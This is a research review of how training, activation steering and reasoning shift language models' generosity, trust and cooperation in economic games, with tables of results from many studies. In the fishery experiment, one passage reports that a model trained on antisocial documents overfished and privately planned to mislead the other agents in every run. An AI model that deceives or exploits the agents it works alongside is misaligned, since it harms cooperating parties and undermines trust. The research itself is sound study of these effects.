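The wording of the prompts may affect the moral version's behavior more than its training does. When Lu and colleagues told the original GPT-4o to be moral, its acceptance rate fell from 92% to 52%. In a variant without cues about the model's identity, the trained moral version accepted 86% of offers. A moral label may make the model enforce fairness even when doing so lowers its own payoff, which the formula does not require.

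Leaving out the identity cues also lowered the rational version's return rate from 55% to 9%. The researchers describe the cues' influence as limited, but this 46-percentage-point drop is larger than the effect of rational training in the main test. Instructions alone did not have the same effect as training. When the researchers told the original GPT-4o to be self-interested, it returned money 97% of the time.

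Training on choices also changed what the models expected from others. In every training example, the assumed partner repaid cooperation only 28% of the time. In the same kind of game, the moral version expected partners to do so 80% of the time, up from 67% in the original GPT-4o. It seems to have learned how to act from the examples and expected others to act the same way, instead of adopting the examples' stated belief about partners.

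The models also played a pricing game in which two sellers competed for 300 rounds. With a prompt that stressed long-run profit, pairs of the original GPT-4o charged an average of $1.84 by the end. Rational pairs charged $1.73 and moral pairs $1.64. Ordinary competition would give a price of $1.47, and a monopolist would charge $1.93. Moral training therefore reduced cooperation between sellers, which benefited their customers. The moral formula doesn't explain this result, because it doesn't include customers' interests. If both sellers charge the same price, each earns the most at the monopoly price, so a seller following the moral formula should charge more than a purely self-interested one. The low prices may come from the moral language in the training answers, but with three runs per condition, they could also be due to chance.

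### Training on descriptions of other people

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed what models believe about people and then measured the models' choices. They used another language model to write four collections of news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and similar documents about people who use AI assistants. All four collections cover the same 1,625 scenarios, but each gives the users a different motive.

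In one scenario, a researcher asks an assistant for help with a literature review. In the prosocial documents, the researcher wants to make findings accessible to the public. In the self-advancing documents, the researcher wants to build a career by legitimate means, and in the task-instrumental ones, the researcher just wants to finish the review. In the antisocial documents, the researcher leaves out contrary evidence and misleads funders. Each collection contains about 12,400 training documents and 11 million words.

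Kumar and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-32B on each collection and repeated the experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The original, prosocial and antisocial versions then played a trust game as an investor with $10. The researchers separately asked how much the model would expect back if it sent the full $10.

OLMo originally sent an unfamiliar person $2.3. It sent $3.4 after prosocial training and $1.1 after antisocial training, even though the antisocial version predicted a slightly higher return ($13.2, compared with $12.6 for the prosocial version). Both forecasts are above $10, so either version would gain by sending everything if its forecast were right.

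Trust as a belief, meaning what a player expects from a partner, therefore does not always match trust as an action, meaning what the player puts at risk. One possible reason is that the two questions came in separate conversations, so the model did not see its forecast when it chose an amount. An average forecast can also hide a high chance of getting nothing. And antisocial training may have reduced the model's concern for the partner, which would lower transfers even if its expectations stayed the same. Whatever the reason, asking a model how much it trusts people does not reliably show how much it will risk in a game.

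In Qwen, beliefs and actions matched better. The prosocial version expected more money back than the antisocial version and sent more to unfamiliar people and users of AI assistants. Both versions sent more than the original Qwen, even though the antisocial one scored lower on a trust questionnaire than the other trained versions. In both model families, the antisocial version sent people less than the prosocial version did, but only OLMo's antisocial version sent them less than the original model. Training on a large set of documents may change how Qwen plays regardless of how the documents portray people.

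In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that versions of Qwen with the same measured level of belief about users sent different amounts of money. They mixed antisocial documents with ordinary web text in varying shares, and also wrote a second antisocial collection that avoided describing how AI assistants behave. When either collection made up 1% of the training text, Qwen agreed with the antisocial account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. But it sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 after training with the original collection and $5.41 after training with the second.

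The researchers also showed Qwen records of ten past exchanges. In some games, a random device set the amount returned instead of the person, and its record contained the same amounts as the person's. The other player still received whatever the device did not return.

| Record of past exchanges | Prosocial version sent | Antisocial version sent |
|---|---|---|
| Generous returns by a person | $8.6 | $7.3 |
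| Generous returns by a user of AI assistants | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Generous returns by a random device | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Low returns by a person | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Low returns by a random device | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial version sent a user of AI assistants about half as much as another person with an equally good record. The prosocial version sent that user much more, but both versions predicted a return of about $15, so expected returns don't explain the difference. When the record showed low returns, the antisocial version sent a person $0.08 and a device $7.20. A general reluctance to risk money should have reduced both transfers, so the antisocial documents seem to have reduced Qwen's trust in people in particular.

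The OLMo results only partly confirm this. After antisocial training, OLMo also sent more to a device with low returns than to a person with the same record ($3.5 compared with $1.5). But the prosocial version of OLMo sent the device even more, $6.5, whereas the antisocial version of Qwen sent the device more than the prosocial version did.

Qwen could still withhold trust after prosocial training. It sent nothing to a person who had given low returns in three exchanges. After ten such exchanges, it sent $4.3, which is surprising because ten low returns are stronger evidence against the partner than three. The length of the record may have affected the choice independently of its content.

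Antisocial training lowered Qwen's opinion of people and also changed its behavior. In a simulated fishery, five agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish, and the stock left after each month's catch doubled, up to 100 tons. If each agent caught 10 tons a month, the fishery could last indefinitely. The researchers placed one antisocial agent among four copies of the original model. The antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average in the first month. None of the 15 groups kept the fishery going for a year, compared with 14 of 15 groups that had a prosocial agent instead.

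Distrust could explain taking fish before others do, but not why the antisocial agent privately planned to mislead the others in the first month of every run. Reading about exploitative people seems to have made the model more exploitative as well as more distrustful. Kumar and colleagues checked whether descriptions of badly behaved AI assistants caused this. Training on the collection that avoided such descriptions also led to collapse in every group, so accounts of exploitative users appear to be enough. Low transfers after antisocial training may therefore reflect selfishness as well as distrust. A version of the game in which the partner could not return anything doesn't resolve this, because the prosocial version gave users of AI assistants more on average, but the amounts varied widely among the three antisocial copies.

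Prosocial training did not improve cooperation beyond the original model's level. Groups of only prosocial agents kept the fishery going for a year in 6 of 15 runs, while groups of the original model did so in all 5 of their runs. Training on the documents also made the models more likely to answer in the wrong format. A short round of reinforcement learning reduced but did not eliminate these errors, so some failures may have come from formatting rather than unwillingness to cooperate.

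### Caution and trust

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested goals much closer to those of ordinary post-training. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model Mistral 7B to be harmless, one to be helpful, one to be honest, and one to be all three. They measured the models' willingness to take risks, not their generosity.

When the researchers asked the models about their attitude to risk, the base model usually described itself as risk-neutral. The copy trained on all three goals gave a risk-averse answer 98% of the time. It was also the most conservative when dividing money between a stock fund and government bonds. Telling it to enjoy risk did not easily reverse its caution. In another test, the models read companies' earnings calls and predicted whether the companies would invest more. The average score fell from 0.124 for the base model to 0.050 after harmlessness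 training and 0.001 after training on all three goals.

This early experiment tested a single small model, and some of its measures probably exaggerate the change. The model may describe itself as risk-averse mainly because that sounds responsible. In one task, the model chose how much of $10 to invest in an asset that was equally likely to double or lose all its value. Each dollar invested returns one dollar on average, so even a slightly cautious investor has reason to invest nothing.

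The result still matters for trust, because sending money to a trustee is risky. Suppose an investor in a trust game has $10, and the trustee has a 60% chance of returning two-thirds of the tripled money and otherwise keeps it all. An investor who sends s dollars ends up with either 10 + s or 10 − s dollars. Sending everything gives $12 on average, so an investor who cares only about the average sends all $10.

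A common way to represent a cautious investor is to have them maximize the average logarithm of their final wealth:

0.6 ln(10 + s) + 0.4 ln(10 − s)

The best amount to send is then $2. This investor expects the same behavior from the trustee as one who sends $10, and is equally indifferent to the trustee's welfare. In a dictator game, giving $5 out of $10 always leaves the dictator with $5, so there is no uncertainty to be cautious about. Training that made a model more cautious could therefore lower the amount it sends in a trust game without changing its altruism.

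Ouyang and colleagues did not use trust games, so we don't know whether their training has this effect. Researchers could test this with the random device used by Kumar and colleagues. If training makes a model cautious, the model should send less than before to both a person and the device, but give the same amount as before in a dictator game.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave away nearly half of its money as dictator but invested far less in the trust game. Part of this gap could come from a preference for equal outcomes rather than from caution. If a player with $100 sends $25, the transfer is tripled and both players end up with $75. A player who wants equality and expects nothing back should therefore send $25, not the $50 that would equalize outcomes in the dictator game. Caution might explain why Llama sent even less than this equal-outcome amount, but so might many features of the prompt.

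### Changing features inside one model

Researchers can also alter a model's choices without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues changed Llama's internal activity while it answered. Researchers at the Federal Reserve did something similar using what they call control vectors.

They started with the two dictator-game prompts that differ only in whether they call the model generous or selfish. At each layer of the network, the model's state is a long list of numbers, h. Subtracting one state from the other gives

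δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

Because many signals overlap in this difference, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a state into a small number of active features from a very large set. Each feature has a direction, d, and often corresponds to a recognizable idea. The product δ · d measures how strongly the difference between the prompts points in a feature's direction. The researchers kept features that scored highly and with a consistent sign across the original pair of prompts and eight variations on it. They then selected the top 2,048, or 0.024% of all the features in the model.

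They then tested whether these features cause generous choices or merely accompany them. While Llama answered the generous prompt, they replaced the strengths of some features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Changing 328 features that tend to be active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, from 49.1%. Changing a similar number of features linked to quick judgments lowered it by 1.0 point, and a random set of the remaining features by 0.6 points. Replacing "generous" with "selfish" in the prompt lowered giving by 27 points, so the 328 features account for more than a third of that effect.

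The researchers also grouped features by the words they make more likely. Features linked to fairness or self-interest, with words such as "split" and "zero", had a large effect on giving, while those linked to feelings, with words such as "sad" and "exciting", had little effect. In *Social Priors*, Kumar and colleagues similarly found that shifting emotion-related activity in Qwen by moderate amounts changed transfers by at most $0.13. In these two models, generosity doesn't seem to depend much on states associated with positive emotions.

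Zhang and colleagues next combined the differences in feature strength into a single vector, f, for each layer, which they could add to the model's state under a neutral prompt:

h′ = h + αf

Steering Llama with α at 1 raised its investment in the trust game from 16.4% of its endowment to 43.2%, while α at −1 lowered it to 2.8%. The steering vector came from the dictator game, but it also shifted offers in the ultimatum game and contributions in the public goods game in the expected direction. The model seems to use some of the same internal features in all of these games.

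It is less certain that these features represent altruism. In every game, the generous answer was also a larger number, because the prompts asked how much to give, send or contribute. Some of the features promote words such as "zero" and "lowest" and others promote "50" and "middle", so the vector might only move answers from small numbers towards half. The vector also raised the minimum offer Llama would accept as a responder. This fits a shift towards half better than it fits altruism, because demanding a higher offer is not generous.

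As a check, the researchers applied the vector to three arithmetic puzzles and found that the answers barely changed. This rules out an effect on every number the model produces. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and a model that is confident in that answer would be harder to steer than one choosing how to divide money. A stronger test would be to ask the model how much of the $100 it would keep. If the vector represents generosity, it should lower that amount.

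The experiment also does not show where the features came from. Llama may have learned them from ordinary text before post-training, or post-training may have created or strengthened them. Applying the same vector to the base model would help distinguish these possibilities. If it changed the base model's giving by a similar amount, the features probably existed before post-training, although post-training could still affect how active they are under a neutral prompt.

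### From deliberate to ordinary training

Deliberate training can increase or decrease giving and trust. OLMo sent more money than its original version after training on one set of documents and less after training on another, and GPT-4o became much less likely to return money after training on only 400 examples. These results do not show that helpful-and-harmless training makes models generous, because the researchers chose material to teach a particular motive or view of people, while developers train chat models mostly on requests unrelated to sharing money.

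Even a few relevant examples could have an effect, because Qwen's stated beliefs changed when antisocial documents made up only 1% of its training text. But those documents all supported the same view of people, while raters may disagree about sharing.

Kumar and colleagues found a hint that ordinary post-training changes how a model describes people's motives. They asked different OLMo checkpoints why people use AI assistants. The pretrained checkpoint's answers emphasized completing tasks, while the final instruction-tuned checkpoint's answers emphasized legitimate self-advancement. The comparison is less exact because the pretrained checkpoint needed some extra conversational training before it could answer. The effect on trust is unknown because the researchers did not test the self-advancing or task-instrumental versions in the trust game.

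A more direct experiment would start from one SFT checkpoint and run preference training twice. The first run would use an ordinary preference dataset, and the second would use the same dataset with every comparison about sharing, fairness or self-sacrifice replaced by one on an unrelated topic. If only the first run increased giving in the dictator game, the likely cause would be raters' views about generosity. If both increased it equally, the cause would more likely be something the two runs share, such as a preference for agreeable answers.

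## Equal splits and giving across generations of chat models

Released chat models often split money equally, but an average near or below half can come from a mix of giving half and giving nothing. Newer models have not become steadily more generous. In one survey covering four GPT models, offers in the ultimatum game rose overall, while gifts in the dictator game rose sharply and then fell. The surveys behind these results did not test base models, so they can't show how much post-training changed giving.

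### Early results for GPT-3.5

Researchers began testing GPT models with economic games soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In an experiment described in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker had GPT-3.5 play a dictator game and a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and it played more fairly and cooperated more than people had. John Horton gave GPT-3 models one-line personalities, such as caring only about fairness or only about their own payoff. The newer versions chose accordingly, but the personalities made no difference to the older versions' choices. That difference could come from better instruction-following rather than a change in generosity.

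*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* reports altruistic behavior in the later version of GPT-3.5, even though its prompt for the dictator game stated that the goal was to earn money for oneself.

### Half or nothing

People's gifts in the dictator game vary widely. *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) cites Engel's meta-analysis, in which 36% of people gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half, 5% gave everything and the other 42% gave other amounts.

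Chat models use far fewer of the possible amounts. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight chat models from eight companies to divide $10 with another participant. They used ten neutral wordings, ten times each. They also varied the amount, the currency and the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model. Most models' typical answer was an equal split under all of these conditions.

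When the models didn't split the money equally, they usually gave away more than half. Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of it, while DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely deviated from an equal split. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception, keeping the larger share more often than the others. The prompt may have encouraged sharing, because it asked the models to "distribute" the money and gave them no reason to keep any.

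Ma had ten models each play 10,000 dictator games with randomly assigned ages, incomes, occupations and personality types. In most of the models, gifts clustered at zero and at half of the stake. Llama-3.1-70B had the smoothest distribution, though it still didn't match the human distribution.

Some of this clustering may come from the design. The recipient was either a stranger, a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards, or a friend. Eight of the ten models gave more to strangers they would meet than to those they would not. A model that always gave nothing to strangers and half to friends would produce both peaks. Ma also excluded answers with faulty arithmetic, which left 96% of the games for Llama-3.1-70B but 5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

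The two peaks also appear when the recipient is always an anonymous participant. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten chat models at five stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees, collecting 300 dictator decisions from almost every model at each stake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in all 300 decisions at three of the stakes, and exactly 20% every time at 2,000 rupees. DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing in all 300 decisions at two stakes and almost nothing at the others.

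For models with more varied answers, the published averages and standard errors are enough to reconstruct part of the distribution. GPT-5.1 gave 38.5% on average at 200 rupees. If it never gave more than half, its answers would vary most if each one were either nothing or half. The standard deviation would then be

√(0.385 × (0.5 − 0.385)) = 0.21

and the standard error for 300 answers would be 0.012, which is the published figure. GPT-5.1 therefore seems to have given half about 77% of the time and nothing about 23% of the time. The standard error also matches this maximum at three of the other four stakes. At 20,000 rupees, where the average gift was 26.7%, the same calculation implies about 53% equal splits and 47% gifts of nothing. Kimi K1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows the same pattern.

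GPT-5.1's average gift at 20,000 rupees was close to the human average of 28%, but the model probably almost never gave that share. It kept everything nearly as often as it split the money equally, so its choices had not narrowed to the equal split.

### Estimating aversion to inequality

Economists often explain equal splits with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. A player values money but dislikes having more than the other player, and also dislikes having less. For a dictator who gives g out of $100, up to $50, the formula is

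u(g) = (100 − g) − a(100 − 2g)

where a is the weight on being ahead. A similar term with its own weight applies to gifts above $50, which leave the dictator behind.

If a is 0.4, keeping everything is worth 100 − 40 = 60 and giving half is worth 50, so the dictator keeps everything. If a is 0.6, keeping everything is worth only 40, so the dictator gives half. Each dollar given costs the dictator $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so the dictator's choice switches at a = 0.5. Giving an amount such as $25 is optimal only when a is exactly 0.5, and then every gift from nothing to half is equally good.

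In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) estimated these weights for open-weight models. They ran ten models through dictator games in three roles. The model either advised a "Player A", took the role of Player A in a game described in the third person, or played directly against the user. The table gives their regression estimates of the share offered when the prompt did not ask for a rationale.

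| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Playing against the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
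| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most models offered close to half in at least one role. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 stayed close to the selfish choice, and Gemma's answers varied so little that the researchers couldn't estimate its weights. Again, several of the averages between zero and half come from a mix of answers near zero and answers near half.

The estimated weight on being ahead is between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the other nine models, and 0.17 for Maverick. The human estimates, from a recent meta-analysis, are 0.42 for being ahead and 0.49 for being behind. These two figures may be the wrong way round, because Cook and colleagues swap the letters that Fehr and Schmidt used for the two weights, but both are well below the estimates for the eight models.

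The size of these estimates is less reliable than the tendency to split equally. Weights of 1.5 and 3.7 both make an equal split the best choice in a standard dictator game, so that choice alone can't distinguish them. The estimates differ because the researchers allow for random variation, and a higher weight makes offers below half rarer. A model may therefore get a high weight partly because its answers are consistent.

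A weight above 1 also implies, implausibly, that a player would destroy money to avoid being ahead. With a at 1.5, keeping $100 while the other player has nothing is worth 100 − 150 = −50, so the player would rather destroy the whole $100. Fehr and Schmidt excluded such values for this reason. The working paper doesn't test whether any model would do this.

The wording of the game could also have raised the offers. Unlike in an ordinary dictator game, the recipient could accept or reject the offer, and the dictator kept the whole pot after a rejection. Some models seem to have mistaken this for an ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%, although a rejection would have earned it more. Gemma 3 wrote that it was betting on the other player accepting something rather than nothing. If models offered money to prevent a rejection,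 their offers overstate their aversion to inequality.

### Masks, personas and control vectors

Cook and colleagues next changed the game's story but kept its payoffs the same. In one version, a currency trader can offer to sell a position to an institutional buyer at a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The discount stands in for the gift, so the trader earns the most by offering none.

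This "masking" moved offers towards zero, and both Llama 4 models stopped offering any discount. The models' written reasoning suggests that the new story made them less likely to draw on published research about dictator games. But the story also replaced a person with an institution and turned sharing into trading, where no one has a duty to give discounts. The result shows that the equal split depends on context, but not how much of it comes from the models recognizing a famous experiment.

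Personas had much less effect. The researchers described 60 fictional Americans to seven of the models and collected about 25,000 answers from each. Differences between personas explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for every other model. Gemma 3 usually offered more with a persona than without one. The other models tended to keep the same preference for equality and justify it in the persona's voice. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, offered 45% and explained the choice as good professional judgment.

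Cook and colleagues also steered models with control vectors, much as Zhang and colleagues steered Llama. They gave a model currency-trading prompts that differed in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent", and took the difference in its internal state. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's state during the ordinary dictator game moved offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half.

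The vector worked even though it came from a different story, so the models seem to represent the choice between profit and fairness similarly in both stories. At extreme settings, it pushed even Gemma 3 towards equal splits. A model that gives nothing without the vector may therefore still have an internal representation of fair sharing.

### Offers above half

In the ultimatum game, some models offer far more than an equal split. People typically offer slightly more than 40%, and half is the most common offer. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models on splits of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Each model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI model.

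The researchers describe three patterns of response. In "Spock mode", a model offers very little and accepts almost anything, as a payoff-maximizing player would. In "human mode", it offers close to an equal split and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode", it gives away well over half. The same model can show different patterns in different roles.

The table gives the average share offered and the lowest share each model would accept as responder. The last two columns give the share of the highest feasible payoff that the proposer lost against an AI responder.

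| Model | Average offer | Lowest accepted share | Payoff lost, playing for itself | Payoff lost, advising a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% | 8% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% | 65% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | 16% | 28% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% | 96% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 62% | 47% | 11% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% | 47% | 56% |

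Llama 3.3 70B rarely behaved like a typical person, although its average offer looks human. It offered about 92% of $10 when playing for itself against another AI, but when advising a person facing an AI, it recommended offering between 7% and 20%, depending on the regression used for the estimate. The DeepSeek model's 33% average also combines very different offers. It offered a person about half at every stake when playing for itself, but advised people to offer an AI only about 10%.

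If a model gives away its own imaginary money but protects a user's, that fits the idea that an assistant has no use for money. Llama 4 Scout showed the same contrast in the Federal Reserve study, offering 46% when it played against the user and 1% when it advised Player A. But Mistral 7B was about equally generous with its own money and a user's, and Phi 4 offered about half in both roles.

"Altruistic" may be the wrong word for offers above half. Many of the models' explanations describe rejection as the main danger and offering more money as a way to reduce it. Mistral 7B, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9 to make acceptance more likely. Hardly any responder would refuse an equal split, so this is poor advice rather than clear evidence of kindness. As Araujo and Uhlig note, the explanations may not show how the models chose.

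The lost payoffs also need careful interpretation, because a proposer can lose money by offering too much or too little. The researchers assume that a human responder accepts any offer of at least 25%, so a proposer can keep at most $75 of $100. An offer of $50 loses a third of that $75, an offer of $90 loses 87%, and an offer of $20 loses all of it because the responder refuses.

For an AI responder, the researchers used the lowest share that the same model had stated as acceptable. The DeepSeek model lost 100% when it advised people because it recommended offering about 10%, which was below its own stated minimum as a responder, so the offers were rejected. GPT-5 mini recommended offering only about 1% on average, so its 96% loss must also come from rejected offers. Llama 3.3's 96% loss when it played for itself, however, came from generosity.

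Araujo and Uhlig conjecture that RLHF may have over-corrected the models towards politeness. They did not test any base models, so they can't tell whether the large offers came from RLHF, an earlier stage of training or the wording of their prompts. The high losses only weakly support the idea, because some came from offers that were too low.

### Successive models from the same developer

Polachek and colleagues provide the best comparison of successive commercial models because they gave all ten the same prompts. They adapted the instructions from a 2011 experiment in northeast India, where people played for up to 20,000 rupees. The prompts tell the model to answer as if it were human. They also point out that the lowest offer lets the proposer leave with the most money. In the original experiment, people offered 19% on average under similar instructions.

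The table averages the five stakes equally. The dates show when the researchers collected the answers.

| Model | Date | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | February–May 2025 | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | February–May 2025 | 49% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | February–May 2025 | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | March 2025 | 7% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025–January 2026 | 22% | 37% |
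| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 41% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | February 2025 | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K1.5 | February 2025 | 35% | 5% |

GPT-5.1 gave less than the older GPT-4 in the dictator game but offered twice as much in the ultimatum game. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro in both games.

The change in the GPT models may reflect better strategic reasoning. Five of the ten models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, gave more when the recipient had no veto, which makes no strategic sense. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered more in the ultimatum game, as people usually do. The prompts may have contributed to the lower ultimatum offers in the five models, because the ultimatum instructions explain at greater length why a responder should accept any positive amount and why the proposer should therefore offer the minimum.

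Differences within a generation can be as large as differences between generations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 41% as dictator and Claude Opus 4.1 gave 3%. This gap is wider than any between successive GPT or Gemini models in the table.

It is somewhat unclear which versions of two models the paper tested. It labels them GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, but its appendix lists identifiers for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The numbers in model names also don't always follow the order of release. The study's GPT-3.5 Turbo version dates from January 2024 and its GPT-4 version from June 2023, so the jump from 15% to 49% is from a newer version to an older one.

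Open models allow a closer comparison between versions. According to Cook and colleagues, Mistral Small 3.2 builds on version 3.1 and follows instructions better. Offers rose in both settings, from 16% in version 3.1 to 29% in version 3.2 when the model played against the user, and from 44% to 51% when it played as Player A. The study doesn't separate the effects of the changes Mistral made between versions.

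None of these surveys includes a trust game, so they don't show whether newer chat models risk more money on a partner. The newest models surveyed date from late 2025, and models released in 2026 may behave differently.

### Disagreements about the same model

Different studies can give very different impressions of the same model or of closely related models, as the examples in the table show. The figures for particular roles and stakes are regression estimates, and the dates are those of the papers.

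| Model | Study and date | Game and prompt | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Cook and colleagues, December 2025 | Dictator, all roles | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Araujo and Uhlig, January 2026 | Ultimatum, $10, playing for itself against an AI | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Araujo and Uhlig, January 2026 | Ultimatum, $10,000, advising a person who faces an AI | 86% |
| GPT-5 mini | Araujo and Uhlig, January 2026 | Ultimatum, all roles and stakes | 8% |
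| GPT-5.1 | Polachek and colleagues, April 2026 | Ultimatum, told to answer as a human | 45% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Cook and colleagues, December 2025 | Dictator, against the user | 49% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | Araujo and Uhlig, January 2026 | Ultimatum, all roles and stakes | 62% |

Gemma 3 appears to be either the most selfish model or one of the most generous, depending on the row. The change of game explains part of this, but it can't explain an offer of 86%. It also can't explain why, as the stakes rose, Gemma's offer to an AI increased when it advised a person but fell from 50% to about 5% when it played for itself.

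The two GPT-5 models played the same game, but one offered more than five times as much as the other. GPT-5 mini is smaller, and its prompts, unlike the other model's, did not ask it to answer as a human. Either difference could have contributed to the gap in offers.

The results for GPT-3.5 also conflict. Brookins and DeBacker found that it was fairer than people, while Polachek and colleagues reported in an IZA discussion paper that it gave only 15%, about half the human average. Their prompt included an argument for giving as little as possible, and they used a later version of the model.

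Even repeating an instruction can change offers substantially. The ultimatum prompt in that paper already began by telling the model to answer as if it were human, but adding "Respond as if you are human" near the end raised offers by an estimated 30 percentage points in Kimi K1.5, 21 in Claude Opus 4.1 and 15 in GPT-4. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's offers, and the model gave exactly 30% in all 1,500 answers. These effects are as large as many of the differences between generations.

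Einwiller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in dictator games. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away much more when the money was called "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount grew, while people tend to give a smaller share of larger sums. DeepSeek's long system prompt made several models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, more generous, but short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually changed little. The paper inconsistently lists Llama 3 70B both as a model that the long prompts made more generous and as one they hardly affected.

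### What changes between generations

A trend across generations doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because developers also change many other things. Newer models learn from different pretraining text, which may include more reports of people's choices in economic games and, increasingly, of language models' choices. A model trained on text saying that people usually offer 40% can repeat the figure without any preference for fairness. In the examples that Polachek and colleagues publish, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning includes the claims that human proposers often offer 30 to 40% and that responders often reject offers below 20%.

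Model size also varies, even within a generation. Llama 4 Scout has about 109 billion parameters and Llama 4 Maverick about 400 billion. In the Federal Reserve study, Scout offered 45% as Player A and Maverick offered 2%. Cook and colleagues suggest that size made the difference, though a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish this.

Many newer models also reason before they answer. Phi 4 offered 54% when it played against the user, while the version with extra reasoning training offered 36%. If a developer replaced an ordinary chat model with a reasoning model, average giving could fall even if preference training had raised it.

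Between generations, developers can also change the raters used in preference training, the reward model and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they can add reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. Two generations can therefore differ in giving because preference training affected them differently, or because something else changed while its effect stayed the same.

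To isolate the effect of preference data, a developer would need to keep the base model and SFT examples fixed, train one version on each generation's preference data, and test every version with the same prompts. Outside researchers can't do this with GPT, Gemini or Claude models because they don't have the base models or the preference data. They could approximate it with an open model family such as OLMo by running preference training on the same SFT checkpoint with older and newer public datasets.

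## Reasoning models and the fall in cooperation

Reasoning could explain part of why generations of chat models differ in how much they give, even where preference training stayed the same. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from five families. The reasoning model gave or cooperated less in every family, but the drop in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 3 to 100 percentage points.

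Reasoning training typically rewards correct final answers rather than the courteous tone or apparent fairness that can win over a rater. It makes the model more likely to produce the chains of steps that led to correct answers. *HyperThink* (2026) calls these chains "thinking traces". A mathematics problem has no second player, so training on such problems doesn't teach the model whether to count the other player's points as well as its own in an economic game.

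### Prompted reasoning in GPT-4o

Li and Shirado first had GPT-4o play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player has 100 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them. The experimenters double the contributions and divide them equally among the four players, so each contribution returns 50 points to the contributor and raises the group's total by 100. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200 points. The prompt stated no goal and described trust and future interaction as uncertain.

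GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it decided in a single step. The researchers then required it to list a fixed number of reasoning steps before choosing. They report in their paper that cooperation fell by roughly 60% with five or six steps. In Petrova's *Smarter AI models show more selfish behavior* (2025), Shirado describes the same change as a cut of nearly half. These descriptions imply a rate between about 36% and 50%. With 15 steps the rate was 33%, so most of the drop came with the first few steps.

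In another condition, GPT-4o answered once and was then told to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and respond again. Cooperation fell by 57.7%. This must be a relative fall, to about 41%, because a rate measured over 100 trials can only change by whole percentage points.

Both tests used GPT-4o with the same weights, so the model became less cooperative without extra training. But its cooperation rate started at 96%, which left little room to rise, and a request to reconsider might lower the rate just by making the model doubt its first answer. Testing reflection on a model that starts by keeping its points would help rule this out.

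The prompt did not ask GPT-4o to maximize its own points. Yet in one trial with five reasoning steps, it compared the consequences of contributing and keeping, then ended with a step about handling uncertainty and maximizing self-interest.

### Ten models in six games

Li and Shirado next tested five pairs of models, running 100 trials of each game per model. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can give 100 points to a partner, who receives double. The table shows the results without reasoning, then with it.

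| Models | Given as dictator | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
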